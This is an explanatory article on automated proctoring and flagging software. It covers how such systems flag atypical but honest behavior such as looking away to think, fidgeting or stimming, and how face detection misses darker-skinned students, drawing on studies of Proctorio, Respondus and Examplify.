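# Automated proctoring and flagging systems that penalize atypical but legitimate behavior

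## How automated systems come to flag people

Automated proctoring and flagging systems are programs that watch, listen to or read what people do and mark, or flag, some of it for attention. Colleges use them on exams that students take at home, employers on recorded job interviews, and social media companies on posts. A flag usually leads to review by a person or directly to a penalty. Some of the people flagged have broken no rule. The program picked them out for doing something most people don't, such as looking away to think, rocking in their seat or speaking with long pauses.

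In February 2022, a 17-year-old at Broward College in Florida took a biology exam at home while Honorlock, a remote monitoring program, recorded her and her screen. A few days later, her professor wrote that Honorlock had flagged her, that the video showed her "frequently looking down and away from the screen before answering questions", and that she was getting a zero. She told the dean that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory. The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions", kept the zero and put a warning on her record. The New York Times, which reported the case in *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm, and a Professor She Had Never Met* (2022), reviewed the 50-second clip used as evidence and could not tell whether she was looking at the table, a phone or notes, and nobody established whether she had cheated.

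### From capture to decision

That email, a rejected job application and a deleted post all result from much the same chain of steps, which begins with capturing data. An exam program takes over the computer's camera and microphone, and some products also record the screen, keystrokes and open browser tabs. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, describe these functions and the 360-degree scan of the room that many students must make with their webcam. Hiring systems start with an audio or video file of the applicant's answers, and social platforms start with the post itself.

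Software then extracts measurable features from the recording, such as whether a face is in view, which way the head points, how long a pause lasts, and which words occur. These features are estimates, and some are inaccurate. Honorlock detected faces with Rekognition, an image-analysis product from Amazon. When the Times ran images of the Florida student through Rekognition, the output gave 99.9 percent confidence that a face was present and that the face was sad, and 59 percent confidence that she was a man.

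Next, the program scores the person's behavior. Developers can train it on thousands of example videos to give high scores to eye and head movements that seem to go with suspicious conduct. Alternatively, the program can compute an anomaly score, which measures how far someone's behavior departs from a norm, usually the group average. Some triggers are simpler. Honorlock, for example, flags a test taker if it detects several faces in the room or if the test taker's face disappears from view. When a program uses graded scores, someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more cheaters but also flags more innocent people.

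A flag is often a colored mark on a timeline. The Florida student's log had a red one a minute into her test. Students may never see the log or its flags. The Washington Post interviewed 14 students, many of whom had been flagged for jotting down notes, reading questions aloud or looking away to think. It also described a "suspicion level" that the software hid from them. Their professors could change which behaviors the software monitored and could ignore its findings.

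After the software flags something, a person is supposed to review it before anyone decides what to do. Case Western Reserve University's *Student Guide to Honorlock* says the instructor watches the video and takes no action if there was no violation. Otherwise, the instructor starts the usual misconduct procedure, and the student can appeal. Practice can be looser. ProctorU, a competitor of Honorlock, found in its own data that anyone opened the videos of flagged behavior only 11 percent of the time, and it then stopped selling a product that left the review to professors. Honorlock says that it never identifies cheaters and that the school decides. The school does make the formal decision, but the student's explanation of what she was doing came only after the professor had entered the zero.

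### Where these systems operate

In a remote exam, the college or examining body sets the rules and rents the software from a vendor. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitoring into live, recorded and automated proctoring. A live proctor watches the student in real time. In recorded proctoring, someone reviews the video and logs after the exam. In automated proctoring, the software picks out suspicious events and passes them to a human proctor. Products combine these types. When flags accumulate on an Honorlock exam, for example, a live proctor may join by chat to find out what is happening. A live proctor may misread a student who looks down to think as easily as the software does, but can ask to see her desk, which someone reviewing the recording days later cannot do. If a penalty follows, it ranges from a warning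 to a failed exam or a disciplinary record.

It is hard to say how many colleges use such software today because the broad counts are old. A 2020 poll cited by Coghlan and colleagues put the figure at 54 percent of institutions. In *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2021), George Veletsianos and Royce Kimmons used a computer program to search the websites of 2,155 US and Canadian colleges and put it at nearly 63 percent. A website search cannot show how many exams the software monitored. Respondus, a vendor, advertises more than 1,500 client colleges and tens of millions of proctored sessions a year. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the business has continued after the pandemic.

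Some of the best-known examiners have been moving away from remote exams. The accountancy body ACCA announced that its students would sit exams in person from March 2026. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that its safeguards could no longer keep pace with cheating that uses AI. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, returned to testing centers for almost everyone in August 2026, and LawHub's *Upcoming Changes to the LSAT Process* gives test security as the reason. Some college teachers are making a similar change. D2L's *Five Findings from the 2026 Time for Class Report That Surprised Us* (2026) classifies 23 percent of surveyed instructors as having reverted to proctored formats. Every Learner Everywhere's *Time for Class 2026 Highlights the Intersection of AI-Integrated Assessment* describes these as controlled formats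 such as in-class exams and handwritten answer booklets, so the figure doesn't measure webcam monitoring.

The LSAT's exceptions to in-person testing cover people who live far from a test center and, according to the organizers quoted in TaxProf Blog's *LSAC Update on In-Person Testing* (2026), "certain medical- or disability-related accommodations". If other examiners require in-person testing with the same exceptions, fewer people will be monitored remotely, and a larger share of them will be disabled.

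In a recorded job interview, the applicant answers set questions on an online platform with no interviewer present. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers now widely use AI to assess these interviews, which they call asynchronous. The employer runs the process with a vendor's software, and the equivalent of a flag is a low score or a mark of "unsuitable", after which the applicant may hear nothing more. Figures on use conflict. Mearian (2025), in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*, reports that 21 percent of US organizations use generative AI to conduct at least initial interviews. That figure comes from a survey by TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests, and it covers conducting interviews rather than scoring them. In Britain, Lai and Hooley (2025) surveyed 155 employers for *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* and concluded that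 AI was not yet widely adopted for recruiting students. The highest rate of use they found for any kind of assessment was 15 percent, for game-based tests. Yet 62 percent of the employers expected to use AI in recruitment, according to the Institute of Student Employers' *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025). By July 2026, an analyst quoted in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, an article from the American human-resources association SHRM, saw adoption "happening at scale", most of all in frontline and campus hiring. The article relies on analysts and vendors, but it is more recent, and employers in the British survey already expected the change.

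Among these settings, content moderation handles the largest volume with the least formal process. Social media companies run classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as harassment or nudity, on what their users upload. A flag can lead to removal, a warning label, reduced reach or a suspended account, and a program may apply the penalty before a person reviews the post. All the large platforms work this way to some degree because no staff could read every post, but how much they let the software decide is a policy choice. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would keep automated scanning for illegal and severe violations but wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. One reason it gave was that there had been too many mistakes.

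### Broken rules, proxies and unusual behavior

Some flags record a violation directly. The University of Iowa's *Guidelines for Using Honorlock Through Spring 2026* forbid hoods and allow hats only with the brim facing backwards, so a picture of a student with her hood up shows a violation, whether or not the rule is reasonable.

Cheating is rarely that obvious, so developers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The Florida student's instructions told her not to look offscreen to read notes. In her case, a camera can detect that she looked offscreen but not whether she was reading notes. A missing face is a proxy for a student who has left the room, though Honorlock's president has said that it can also happen when people cover their face with their hands in frustration. A proxy's usefulness depends on how much more often cheaters show the behavior than honest people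 do, which developers can learn only by checking.

An anomaly score may not even need a proxy for misconduct. It measures how much a person's movement, speech or typing differs from other people's, and anyone who acts on it assumes that unusual behavior is suspicious. Kwapisz and colleagues note that proctoring algorithms look for anomalies "which researchers claim indicate cheating". By contrast, Ohio State University's *Honorlock Syllabus Language* advises instructors to assure students that fidgeting and looking around are normal and do not count as cheating.

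### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and 50 of them cheat. The counts below are invented, to show what the standard terms mean.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Did not cheat | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flag on someone who did nothing wrong, and this example has 95. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people the system flags, which is 95 of 950, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of violations the system flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The base rate is the share of everyone screened who committed a violation, which is 5 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who committed a violation, which is 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.

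In the table, the software wrongly flags 10 percent of honest students, yet a flagged student is only 30 percent likely to have cheated. Honest students so greatly outnumber cheats that even a small share of them makes up most of those flagged. The two rates are easy to confuse, and a professor who hears only the first may infer that a flagged student is 90 percent likely to have cheated.

Filling in such a table for a real exam requires knowing who cheated, and usually nobody does. ProctorU reported some kind of misconduct in over 200,000 of three million exams, about 7 percent. That figure is based on the company's own conclusions, so it leaves out cheaters who weren't caught and includes any honest students whom proctors misjudged. The Florida student belongs in the left-hand column of the table, but nobody can say in which row.

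The total can also hide which honest students make up the 95 false positives. If 50 of the honest students habitually look away from the screen to think, and the software flags half of them, they account for 25 of the false positives. The other 900 honest students account for 70, a rate of just under 8 percent. The overall rate is still 10 percent, but the rate for students who look away is 50 percent.

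### Who counts as atypical

"Atypical" here means unusual in whatever the system measures and does not imply a diagnosis. A gaze tracker can register unusual eye movements from a parent minding a small child during an exam, or from a student whose younger siblings are making noise in the next room. People from other cultures or language communities may hold eye contact, pause or phrase things in ways the developers did not have in mind. Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, may fidget, avoid looking at a face or stim (make repetitive movements such as rocking). Kwapisz and colleagues list stimming, fidgeting and going to the bathroom among the behaviors that have caused disabled students to be falsely suspected.

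The social model of disability locates disability in the barriers created by society and the physical environment, not in a person's impairment. Some scholars object that impairments also cause difficulties that no redesign can remove. The model is at least a useful way to think about flagging systems, since a blind student who has taken exams without trouble can be accused of cheating once a gaze tracker is switched on.

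Bias involving disability is harder to test for than most other kinds of software bias, partly because disabilities vary so much. A tremor adds movement to a recording and facial paralysis reduces expression, so two disabled people can score at opposite ends of the same scale while their average may look ordinary. A developer who tests "disabled users" as one group could find no problem even though the software misjudges both people.

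No one has a reliable list of people with disabilities. Many students with exam accommodations have what Kwapisz and colleagues call a "hidden" disability, meaning a learning, cognitive or psychiatric condition. Some of them do not think of themselves as disabled or choose not to disclose it. Job applicants also have reason not to disclose a disability, since doing so could hurt their chances of being hired.

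A person's condition may change from day to day with pain, tiredness, medication or nerves, so a recording of how someone behaved in a September exam is an unreliable guide to how they will behave in December. Anxiety makes stimming and fidgeting worse, and the 16 students whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed described the monitoring itself as a source of anxiety. The camera may therefore help produce the movements that the software flags.

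## Choosing what an exam monitor should look for

Whether exam software flags a student for fidgeting depends on which behaviors it counts and how heavily it weights them. The vendor makes some of these choices, and a professor often makes the rest on a settings page. Proctorio, a monitoring program that runs inside the Chrome browser, is a useful example because a group at the University of Twente in the Netherlands described how it scores students and then tested it on people whose conduct they knew.

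### How a suspicion score is built

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues describe two kinds of measurement that Proctorio uses. Metrics record things such as head and eye movement, sound, a second face, copying and pasting, or leaving the room, and each metric has a weight. Abnormalities record how far a student's behavior differs from the group average, and each one is either on or off. Proctorio calls a saved set of these choices a profile. The program calculates a suspicion level between 0 and 100 from the weighted metrics and the number of abnormalities. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high.

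The default profile that the Twente group used gave head and eye movement the same weight as leaving the room or having a second face in the picture. The group also tried a profile that tripled the weight on sound and switched on an abnormality for it. One honest student's recording scored 51 under the default profile and 69 under this one, so its level rose from medium to high. According to Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021), instructors can change the weights at any time, including after an exam, and Proctorio then recalculates the level.

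Proctorio now writes on its blog that the suspicion level is zero by default and that nobody is flagged until an administrator changes the default. That doesn't match the Twente study, where the default profile produced levels as high as 51, so the company has probably changed its defaults since. It also writes that the software follows the administrator's rules "without making any judgments". That is true in a narrow sense, but the company decided which behaviors administrators could select, and these included head and eye movement.

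Abnormalities deserve a separate look because they compare one test taker's actions with the rest of the exams in the class, according to Temple University's guidance for instructors. The example below uses invented numbers and a much simpler scoring rule than Proctorio's.

Ten students take an exam. Nine of them turn their heads away from the screen 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13 times. Their average is 10, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, is 2. The tenth student looks away 18 times to think, which is 4 standard deviations above the average. If a rule gives 10 points for each standard deviation above the average, this student gets 40 points.

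| Student | Head turns | Average of the others | Standard deviation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, looks away to think | 18 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Same student, in a class that does its working on paper | 18 | 17 | 4 | 2.5 |

The student's 40 points would put her in Proctorio's medium band and at the top of her class. If one of the other nine students cheated while facing the screen and turned away the average 10 times, the rule would give that student no points. In a class where everyone keeps looking down at scrap paper, she would get 2.5 points for the same 18 turns. The calculation doesn't take the rules of the exam into account.

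The spread matters as much as the average. Students who fear the camera try to sit still. Kwapisz and colleagues heard from one student who leans toward the screen to see better and tried not to during an exam. As more students manage to keep still, the standard deviation shrinks, and a classmate who can't ends up more standard deviations from the average.

Instructors then see students ranked by suspicion level. Cal State Fullerton tells its staff that Proctorio lists students from the highest level to the lowest, colored from red to green, so that they can quickly find attempts to review. Some students will rank near the top even if no one cheated. Bergmans and colleagues cite advice from the Technical University of Eindhoven that someone should always review the highest 20 percent of levels. In a class of 30 honest students, this would put six under review.

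### The experiment at Twente

Bergmans and colleagues paid 30 computer science students to take an ungraded imitation of a test they had already taken. They asked six students to cheat in ways of their own choosing, five to act nervously by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual, and the other 19 to behave as in a real exam. Six staff members who did not know the students' roles reviewed the recordings. They watched the full video if its level was above 30, checked the marked moments if it was between 21 and 30, and otherwise only spot-checked the video.

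Proctorio rated none of the six cheaters as suspicious, and the reviewers caught one. It also rated none of the 24 honest students as suspicious, while the reviewers wrongly suspected one. Under the default profile, the two highest suspicion levels, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students. The researchers then used two stricter profiles, which they had built to catch the cheaters they already knew about. Some cheaters rose above 60, but so did some honest students. Finally, the researchers tried to tune the settings to each cheater separately, but for three of the six, no combination put the cheater in the top 20 percent.

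This result undercuts the claim that the software catches cheaters. It also doesn't support the claim that restless honest students usually get high suspicion scores, since acting nervous produced no false alarms.

Both halves of the result are weak evidence, though, because so few students were tested. Even if the software wrongly rated 45 percent of nervous students as suspicious, it would have about a one in twenty chance of clearing all five. Even if it caught 39 percent of cheaters, it would have about the same chance of missing all six. The students were volunteers from one technical subject with nothing at stake, and the group tested only one product. People with tics also often can't stop moving at will, as someone fidgeting for an experiment can.

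The settings also limit the finding about nervousness. All three profiles left the abnormality for head and eye movement off, so the software never compared students' movement with that of the class, as it does in the example above. Temple tells instructors who customize their settings that it is useful to select all the environmental abnormalities, which include this one. Nobody at Twente tested how that affects restless students. The reviewers did notice that some students were flagged many times for looking away because they were restless or working out an answer on paper, though their overall levels stayed below the high band.

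Most of the students still believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo, which works because people believe in it. If the benefit comes from that belief, a movement score adds little, since students who are deterred by a camera don't know what the software does with the footage. The researchers suggest that a live proctor watching a small group without recording would deter students equally well, though they did not test this.

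### What looking away means

Looking away from the screen, the proxy in the Florida student's case, has an obvious innocent cause. People look away when they are thinking hard, and more often as questions get harder. Psychologists have studied this for decades under the name gaze aversion. Looking away also seems to help people answer correctly. Doherty-Sneddon, Riby and Whittle (2011), in *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder*, summarize earlier research in which it improved accuracy, and they note that people look away from video cameras as well as from faces.

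One experiment gave 27 mental arithmetic questions, at three levels of difficulty, to 20 autistic children and teenagers and a comparison group. Both groups looked away most while thinking, and more as the questions got harder. The autistic participants looked away more than the comparison group while listening to the question. So an exam monitor that counts glances away from the screen will partly be measuring how hard the exam is, for autistic and other students alike.

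Much of this research took place face to face, unlike an exam taken alone on a laptop. *Gaze aversion*, a study of 36 eight-year-olds, compared questioning in person with questioning over a live video link. The children looked away less over the link, but the difficulty of the question very strongly affected how much they looked away in both conditions. *Reading the mind through the eyes* (Zehngut and Yuval-Greenberg, 2025) reports that people also look away when they are alone, though less often and less widely. In its experiment, 120 observers watched silent five-second clips and could tell better than chance whether the person was thinking, listening or tapping. None of the people in the clips was cheating, so the experiment doesn't show that a proctor can tell someone who is thinking from someone reading a note.

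*Characterizing Learners' Complex Attentional States During Online Multimedia Learning* (Chandran, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how often people look away while still on task. It tracked the eyes of 98 people studying Newton's second law on a computer. Each participant also wore a camera and was interviewed afterward about the moments when they had looked elsewhere. The learners spent 18.8 percent of their time looking away while thinking about the material, which included taking notes, and 2.2 percent looking away while thinking about something else. Nearly nine-tenths of the time they spent looking away was therefore on task. An exam differs from a lesson, and people who know that researchers are watching may overstate how hard they were concentrating. The method is still instructive, because the eye tracker alone could not distinguish the two states.

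Duolingo has a strong interest in catching cheaters on the English test it sells, which people take at home and many universities accept, but its developers reached a similar view of their own software. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that estimates the direction of a test taker's gaze in each video frame and plots the frames as dots. A proctor who sees a suspicious glance can select that region of the plot and jump to every other moment when the person looked the same way. The developers warn against using the plot alone to decide that someone looked away, since it shows a direction and not a place on the screen. They expected software working without a proctor to do poorly. Eleven proctors tried the tool on 300 sessions and rated it favorably, but the study did not measure whether they made better decisions.

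Duolingo has also dealt with the problem by making the proxy itself a rule. Its official rules for test takers include "Do not look away from the screen", and its blog lists this first among the most commonly broken rules. *How to avoid Duolingo English Test broken rules* (Wenborn, 2026), an article sponsored by Duolingo, says that test takers may stop to think but should keep their gaze forward. A company representative told Times Higher Education that proctors cannot always confirm that a person is reading answers, but that any suspicion of it means no certified result.

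Test takers can read a rule like this before the test, and a proctor who sees someone look off to one side for a long time doesn't have to guess why. But the rule hurts honest people who think better when they look away. Although their behavior is atypical at most, the rule makes it a violation, so any count of false positives will leave them out. Duolingo seems to enforce the rule less strictly than it is worded. Another of its representatives told Times Higher Education that proctors know people look around, or down to type, when they are alone. That leaves test takers unsure how much looking away is too much.

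### Are neurodivergent people's eyes and movements different?

The best direct evidence from webcams does not fully support the common assumption among critics of gaze monitoring that neurodivergent people will set it off far more than others. *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence* (Jaiyeola, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 354 people recruited online, about half of whom described themselves as neurodivergent. Each read 40 paragraphs about consumer psychology while software estimated their gaze through an ordinary webcam. After removing poor recordings, the researchers trained models on data from the remaining 332 people to tell the two groups apart.

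The best model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.60, meaning it would score a randomly chosen neurodivergent reader above a randomly chosen neurotypical one about 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent and a perfect model 100 percent. The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.14. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to labeling about 57 percent of cases correctly.

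The two groups' gaze overlapped heavily, so most neurodivergent students should not be expected to stand out. The overlap also means that a vendor cannot use gaze to recognize neurodivergent students and make allowances for them. Jaiyeola and colleagues say that nobody should use their method to diagnose or single out a student. Their result does not show that gaze monitors are fair, partly because a small difference between groups can matter when only extreme scores trigger a flag. Webcam tracking is also noisy, which tends to make real differences harder to detect. The researchers discarded nearly 30 percent of the paragraph recordings for poor or missing gaze data, whereas a monitoring program has to handle whatever the student's webcam sends it.

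Human observers show a clearer bias. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer filmed 30 autistic and 29 neurotypical people answering questions about an envelope containing $20. None had taken the money, and all truthfully said so. The researchers showed the videos to 1,410 observers, one video each. About half rated how deceptive the person seemed, and the rest rated credibility. On a deception scale from 2 to 12, the autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher on average than the neurotypical speakers.

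The researchers had expected particular behaviors, such as avoiding eye contact or repetitive movement, to explain the gap in ratings. None of the five behaviors they coded did, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of them. Observers most often gave gaze aversion as the reason for their judgment, but it didn't predict how deceptive they thought a speaker was once the researchers allowed for the other behaviors. Trainee psychologists who didn't know who was autistic rated the autistic speakers as more likely to have some condition, so something about their overall manner was visible. With only 59 speakers, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in a single behavior. A follow-up, *The Effect of Autistic Behaviors on Evaluations of Deception and Credibility* (2022), reported three experiments with everyday interviews in which people seemed more deceptive when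 they showed such behaviors, but the effects were weak.

The study involved people judging interviews, not software judging exams. Still, if the bias comes from a person's whole manner, a model trained on human judgments of who looks suspicious may keep that bias even if eye contact is removed from its list of features. More hopefully, when the researchers told the same observers that the speaker might be autistic, the gap in perceived deception was no longer significant. The observers had inferred deceit to explain unusual behavior, and they stopped once they had a better explanation. Lim and colleagues also review a body of research that finds no evidence that liars avoid eye contact or fidget more than people who are telling the truth.

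Recent eye-tracking studies of conversation do not support the common claim that East Asians avoid eye contact, according to Hessels, Iwabuchi and colleagues (2025), who compared Japanese and Dutch participants in *Gaze behavior in face-to-face interaction*. Conversation differs from an exam, so whether a gaze monitor would disadvantage East Asian test-takers is still an open question. A vendor should measure any difference in gaze before dismissing it or correcting for it.

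### Acts, proxies and anomalies

The safest thing for an exam monitor to report is an act that the rules forbid. *Cheating Detection Pipeline for Online Interviews and Exams* (2021) describes a research system that reports only three events: the presence of another person, the presence of a device, and the candidate's absence. It timestamps each event so the proctor can watch only those parts of the video. A student can understand and respond to such a flag, and a reviewer can usually see whether it is right. But a flag isn't proof of cheating, because a small child may have wandered in, or the camera may have lost the student's face and caused the software to report an absence that never happened.

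The drawback is that the system cannot detect anything outside the camera's view, and a poor camera angle can make it miss things or raise false alarms. Its developers suggest adding voice analysis and gaze tracking to catch more. Many designers probably start this way, with a short list of acts, and add proxies later.

A vendor can also name a proxy after the act it is meant to detect. Constructor, which sells a monitoring program, publishes a table of the violations its software detects, how it registers each one and whether each affects the score. The software registers a second person when it finds two faces, and "looking away from the screen" when the examinee's head is slightly turned to one side. The table lists both as violations, although two faces are close to what the rule forbids and a slightly turned head is far from reading a note.

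The best argument for proxies is that some cheating happens out of sight. Duolingo says it weighs signals across the whole test session rather than relying on any single one, and that a human proctor reviews every session to separate suspicious behavior from natural test-taking behavior. This design is sensible, but the company gives no error rates for it in that description. How much combining signals helps depends on whether they are independent.

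In the earlier invented exam, 5 percent of students cheat, so the odds that a given student is cheating are 1 to 19. Suppose cheaters are twice as likely as honest students to look away. A student who looks away then has odds of 2 to 19, or a probability of just under 10 percent. If the student also shows an unrelated signal that is ten times as common among cheaters, such as an answer that closely copies a published text, the odds rise to 20 to 19, or about 51 percent. If the second signal is instead a head turn, the odds hardly change, because people who look away usually turn their heads. A monitor that adds up gaze, head movement and pauses may therefore count a student stopping to think as three separate pieces of evidence.

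Whether a behavior suggests cheating also depends on the exam's rules. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* warns that open-book exams are more likely to trigger "false flags" because students look up and down at their notes, and it advises against using Proctorio for these exams.

An anomaly could reasonably lead an instructor to study how a whole class behaved or whether a question had leaked, but it is a poor reason to open a case against one student. Anomaly scores don't require designers to list the ways of cheating in advance, so they might catch a new method. But at Twente the cheaters mostly looked ordinary, and honest students received the highest suspicion levels. Better sensors won't fix the problem for people with unusual bodies or habits, because a program that measures rocking with perfect accuracy will still flag a student who rocks.

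### Putting the choice in writing

Respondus tells instructors that "Flags aren't cheating" and that a flag marks a preset event or an anomaly that may need a closer look. Instructors who follow that advice need a standard to judge the flag against, so before the exam, a college can write down what each flag means. Constructor's table would be a reasonable first draft. Duolingo says it keeps its proctors' decisions consistent partly through clear guidelines on when a test taker has broken a rule.

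For each behavior the software flags, the document should give the rule in the words students will read. It should state what the software measures, how long or extreme the behavior must be before it counts, and whether it compares the student with a fixed limit or with the class. It should also give the evidence that cheaters behave this way more than honest students, the innocent explanations a reviewer must consider, and the further evidence needed before anyone acts on a flag.

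An entry for a second person in the room is easy to write. The rule is that students take the exam alone, the software looks for two faces for more than a few seconds, the innocent explanations include a child or flatmate passing through, and the reviewer looks for signs that the other person helped. An entry for looking away is harder to write because it lacks evidence. The studies above show that honest people look away to think, but none of them measured how much more often cheaters do it. A college that cannot fill in the evidence line should switch the metric off, or at least give it a weight of zero.

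The document should also name behavior that never counts, such as rocking, reading a question aloud or leaning in to see, so that an instructor doesn't have to decide each time. The document has to change with the exam, because an open-book test makes looking down at notes legitimate. It should also record the weights, the boundaries between levels, and who may change them. Proctorio lets an instructor reweight an exam after students have taken it, so a student who asks why she scored 69 should be able to find out whether and when anyone changed the settings.

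## Checking that the camera detects every face

If the software misses a student's face, it may report her as absent even though she has done nothing unusual. Choosing carefully which behaviors to flag doesn't prevent this.

### Detecting a face and recognizing it

Face detection means finding the faces in an image, which *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) describes as drawing a box around each one without trying to tell whose it is. Face recognition depends on detection, because it compares the face in the box with a known one to check or establish identity. Some exam programs do both. For example, Respondus says its webcam program, Respondus Monitor, creates a template of the facial features of whoever starts the exam and compares it with anyone who appears later, so it can alert the instructor if a different person takes over.

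A detector can miss a face or find one where there isn't any, for instance in a poster. Recognition software can fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false non-match), which puts an honest student under suspicion, or match pictures of two different people (a false match), which lets a hired substitute through.

In 2020, Respondus Monitor flagged a recording as "missing from frame" when it lost the student's face, and as "low facial detection" if it lost the face for a significant part of the exam. It used these and other flags to rate each recording high, medium or low priority for review, and put the high-priority recordings at the top of the instructor's page. If the instructor allowed it, the program also interrupted students to warn them that their face was missing.

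### The Louisville study

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues collected the instructors' reports for 357 students at the University of Louisville in fall 2020, using one exam from each of four large science and technology courses. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, based on the photos students took of themselves at the start of the exam.

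| Average per student | Lighter skin (129 students) | Medium skin (187) | Darker skin (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 92% | 87% | 78% |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 0.83 | 1.39 | 4.79 |
| All flags | 1.19 | 1.91 | 6.07 |
| Share of the exam under a flag | 1.56% | 3.33% | 7.64% |

Students with darker skin got about five more flags per exam than students with lighter skin, and about four of those five were for being missing from the frame because the software had failed to detect their faces. They were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority score, although the software rated 82 percent of all students low. In a comparison by self-reported race, the software detected Black students' faces less often than White students' faces and gave Black students more flags.

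Women with darker skin fared worst. They were 5.6 times as likely as women with lighter skin to be flagged. Most of the comparisons for men with darker skin were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the software treated these men well. There were only 17 of them, compared with 24 women with darker skin, and the software detected the men's faces 81 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the women.

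The researchers watched the 298 recordings still available to check whether the students with darker skin moved around more or cheated more. They found no significant differences by skin tone, race or sex in possible cheating, background noise, or students covering their faces or leaving the picture. But they noted only whether a student left the picture, not how often, so they could have missed a difference in frequency.

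The researchers saw possible cheating in 12 recordings, none of them of Black students. The software had rated eight of the 12 low priority, two medium and two high, so an instructor who watched only the high-priority recordings would have seen two of them. These 12 are a poor stand-in for known cheaters, however, because the researchers' signs of cheating included repeatedly looking off camera, which honest people also do when they think.

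Students with darker or medium skin were lit from behind or from the side slightly more often, which makes a face harder to detect. Lighting probably explains only part of the gap, since Black and White students differed in detection but not significantly in lighting. Poor lighting also doesn't excuse the software if it detects a lighter face in the same room. According to Kwapisz and colleagues, Black and Afro-Latina students have reported shining bright lights on their faces so that exam software would detect them. The Amsterdam student Robin Pocornie objected to needing a lamp in the complaint that Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* addresses. Yoder-Himes and colleagues add that telling students with darker skin to use extra light reminds them, just before an exam, that the software treats them differently.

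The study covers one version of one product at one university, and the group with darker skin was small. Skin tone was hard to classify. Two researchers rated 40 of the photos on a six-point scale and agreed exactly on only 47 percent, though they were within one point on 97.5 percent, so the study uses three broad groups. The flag counts were very uneven (one student had 57), so a few people may account for much of the average of 6.07, but the statistical tests were based on ranks, which a few extreme values can't distort much. The researchers did not find out whether any instructor accused a student because of the flags.

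### When the software fails to match a face

In 2020, law student Areeb Khan tried to sign in for a practice bar exam on the exam program Examplify and got the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." More light didn't help, even in the brightest room of his apartment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*.

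In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) tested the face recognition model in Examplify, a program used by 99 of the top 180 US law schools. Examplify compared each student's face with a stored photo before the exam and, if the school chose, at intervals during it. They found that Examplify used a free, ready-made model called face-api.js. They ran this model and four others on collections of face photos and measured how often each model rejected the right person and how often it accepted the wrong one.

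Averaged over four collections, face-api.js had a false non-match rate of 11.47 percent, so about one honest student in nine would fail a check. The rate ranged from 0.66 percent on a collection of government photos to 22 percent on one from uncontrolled settings. But on the government photos, it accepted the wrong person 21 percent of the time. Another model, VGG-Face, rejected the right person in 1.9 to 4.1 percent of comparisons but accepted the wrong one in 42 to 83 percent. If a college demands fewer rejections from such models, the check may let a substitute take the exam.

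The racial gaps depended on the photos. On a collection from an image search, face-api.js failed to match 20 percent of Black people and 13 percent of White people. On the photos from uncontrolled settings, the figures were 23 and 22 percent, and on the government photos the rate was higher for White people, at 1.1 percent against 0.57 percent. A vendor's figure for a single collection is therefore weak evidence for or against a racial gap. Errors also rose sharply when the lighting differed from that of the stored photo, which can easily happen in an exam that starts in daylight and ends after dark. None of the collections came from real exams, so 11.47 percent isn't an estimate of how many law students Examplify turned away.

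Face recognition software usually scores how similar two faces are and accepts a match if the score is above a threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reviews research in which using the same threshold for everyone produced different error rates for different groups, partly because the groups' scores are distributed differently.

### What vendors and researchers have published since

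Respondus has changed its program since both studies were done. It now prompts students to tilt the camera if only the top of their face is showing, and Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor* describes detection as good enough to work in very dark rooms. Instructors can choose from three sensitivity levels, and Grand Valley State University's *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results* explains that the strictest adds a flag for a partially missing face. A stricter setting can therefore raise the number of flags even if the detector has improved.

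Respondus writes that it systematically tests its algorithms for fairness by age, gender and skin tone, and offers a white paper on the method, but its summary gives no error rates. In *Important Respondus Monitor Announcement*, Thompson told University of Alabama staff that Respondus had disabled face detection for all the university's users because of concerns about the feature. Students there still get a prompt to position the camera, and can then start the exam.

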